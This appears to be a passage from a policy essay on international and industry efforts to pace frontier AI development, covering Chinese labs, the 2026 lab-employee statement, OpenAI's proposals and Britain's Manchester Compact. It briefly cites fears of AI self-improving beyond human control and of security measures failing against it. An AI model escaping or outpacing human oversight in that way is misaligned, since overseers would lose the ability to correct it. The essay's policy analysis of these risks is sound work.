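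Chinese AI companies make promises about safety while spending heavily on more capable systems. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments drafted by a Chinese industry alliance, including a promise to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Zhipu AI had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul that May, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. On paper, at least one Chinese lab has therefore agreed to stop in some circumstances without waiting for its rivals, but the signatories set the thresholds themselves and nobody can penalise them for ignoring the promise.

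Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AI as capable as people would be only a stage on the way to superintelligence. He said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already planned for AI and cloud computing over three years. By comparison, Amazon expected to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict that everyone will need much more of it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also named AGI as his company's goal, and said in 2024 that its main problem was the American ban on advanced chips.

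Some Chinese company heads say they are aiming for superintelligence, but the government's plans look different. In August 2025 the State Council told the country to spread AI devices and agents through the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. This fits Kyle Chan's testimony that policymakers want useful AI more than AGI. It is still unclear what they would do if they came to believe a decisive lead was possible, and the Qiushi essay suggests that people close to the leadership have begun to think about an intelligence explosion.

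Chinese labs have considerable freedom unless the government wants to stop them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Beijing did not plan it as a national champion. But the state can intervene at several points. Developers must register public chatbots with the authorities before release, which lets officials block a product. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. If the government can stop companies from buying hardware they want, it could probably also make them respect a limit on training.

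A lab in China could therefore slow down by itself, but it would probably need its government's permission to promise a foreign competitor that it would stay slow, or to let that competitor's auditors in. Its promise would be about as credible as its government's. This may help a deal between governments, since Beijing could bind its companies more easily than Washington could. But Washington would worry that Beijing could just as easily order a lab to continue in secret.

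### Who signed the July appeal?

In the United States, the pressure for a slowdown comes largely from the companies. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026, says that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research and that progress might then exceed anyone's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support work on tools for setting the pace, but does not specify the tools, who should use them, or any level of capability at which to slow down.

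Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text of the statement and a list of prominent signatories. Dario Amodei is the only head of a leading lab on that list, and several other Anthropic founders also signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Almost nobody from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed, and the list includes nobody from a Chinese lab.

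| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These percentages use LinkedIn's staff numbers, which include salespeople and lawyers, and Mowshowitz thinks senior people were much more likely to sign. The total had risen from 1,224 to 1,324 by the time the software developer Simon Willison described the statement. Even so, most employees did not sign. They may have disagreed, been cautious or been too busy.

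According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories do not really agree with one another. Mowshowitz quotes one OpenAI employee who opposes stopping, while another can imagine an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with. Such a broad group could sign because the statement asks only for the option to slow down. They still have to work out when to use it.

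Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement's wording was too soft. He argued that "security measures" would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and that if engineers disagreed as badly about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the statement had to be vague to get so many signatures. Both are probably right. A statement that frightened the public more would have better reflected what many signatories think, but fewer executives would have signed it.

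OpenAI's role makes the appeal harder to dismiss as a staff revolt. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped to shape the text and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Plan A predicts that the leading companies will fight a deal. So far they have asked for the means to make one, though that is a much smaller commitment than giving up a lead.

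### From an appeal to common standards

The companies went further in the autumn. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking developers to slow the improvement of their best models until safety work could catch up. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that he also proposed giving independent evaluators permanent access to each lab, much like employees have. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay's direction and had suggested in July that the industry set up a standards body under federal supervision, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

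Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping. In a post that The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises, he accepted that progress would be slower than it could be. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe enough, before any training run it expects to make a model much more capable. He thought the labs should not wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption, and that they needed the government most to coordinate with other countries. He and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

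OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been talking since the summer, apparently about safety rather than a joint slowdown. Antitrust law may be part of the reason. OpenAI says the talks don't need an antitrust waiver, but Amodei has asked the government to consider one. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which Asianet Newsable reports is now part of the annual defence bill, would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. It would not let them agree on how fast to develop AI. The exemption would help American labs both cooperate on safety and keep their lead over China, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

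Some competitors distrust the effort. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs could use stricter safety rules to protect their lead, because they would be writing the rules for everyone else. People in China make the same complaint about a slowdown. The warning about who sets the standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the leading labs are insincere, since a company can worry about its technology and also like rules that suit it.

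Companies' actions are more informative when they put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later acknowledged that this had set it back competitively. So a leading developer will pause alone for a short time when its own systems have alarmed it, but this does not show that it would pause for a year while others carried on.

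On 30 November OpenAI proposed something closer to a shared development plan. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that developers should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. The first threshold would concern whether humans could still monitor what a model was doing.

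This resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, with the companies in place of the two governments. The proposal needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Every developer can calculate perplexity, which would make it easier to agree on a limit, but they would have to use the same test material and somebody would have to check their results. Later training can also make a model much more useful while hardly changing how well it predicts text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still pull ahead. Unless Chinese labs joined, the standards would produce the outcome Washington says it fears most, with American companies waiting while China catches up.

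### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Long before these proposals, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it, without asking for anything in return. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

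If OpenAI kept the promise, the benefit would depend on how many competitors remained. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, with maximum enmity, µ = 1 and capabilities unknown, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If one drops out, the other has nobody to race and can take every precaution. With five teams, losing one lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to 75 percent. In a crowded race, OpenAI's help would matter more than its withdrawal, because it would put the leader further ahead of everyone else. In the version of the model where teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader takes more care when it is further ahead.

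The conditions leave OpenAI a lot of discretion, since it would have to decide that a careful rival with good values was ahead and close to AGI. Tan's "saviour premium" is a reason to doubt that it ever would, because a developer that considers itself the most careful will always find something wrong with the others. The promise also would not help in the case that worries Washington, since OpenAI would hardly regard a project under the Chinese government as value-aligned. Even with an American rival, an agreement to stop competing could run into the antitrust problem that Felstead describes.

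It is unclear whether the clause still binds OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its new for-profit company adopt the Charter. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* concluded that the commitment "remains binding". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the concession but pointed out that the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it would have to be to bind the company legally. The two accounts may differ mainly in what they mean by binding. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI abandoned the whole Charter, but they would find it hard to prove that the time to stop competing had come.

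In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside for a safer project, according to Euronews (2026). The Charter was still on its website in June. In September Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it still stands by the commitment and explain how it would do so in practice.

OpenAI's position would depend heavily on whether helping a rival counts as a safety decision. On safety and security, its directors may consider only the company's mission. On other matters they can also weigh the interests of shareholders, who would lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing. The company reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. It has not published how it decides which matters count as safety and security. Its safety committee can block a model's release, which is a much smaller step than helping a competitor win, and the committee's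 chairman has testified that it formally asked for delays twice.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British AI law.

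Washington and Beijing have already discussed several of these subjects, including human control, incident warnings and the testing of models, so a statement of principles should be possible. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump has promised to oppose any global regulation of AI, so Britain may have to choose between a text with few commitments and one that the United States will not sign.

China has less reason to object to the forum because it has long asked for international governance. Its answer on independent checks would reveal more than another statement in favour of human control, because the checks would apply to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.
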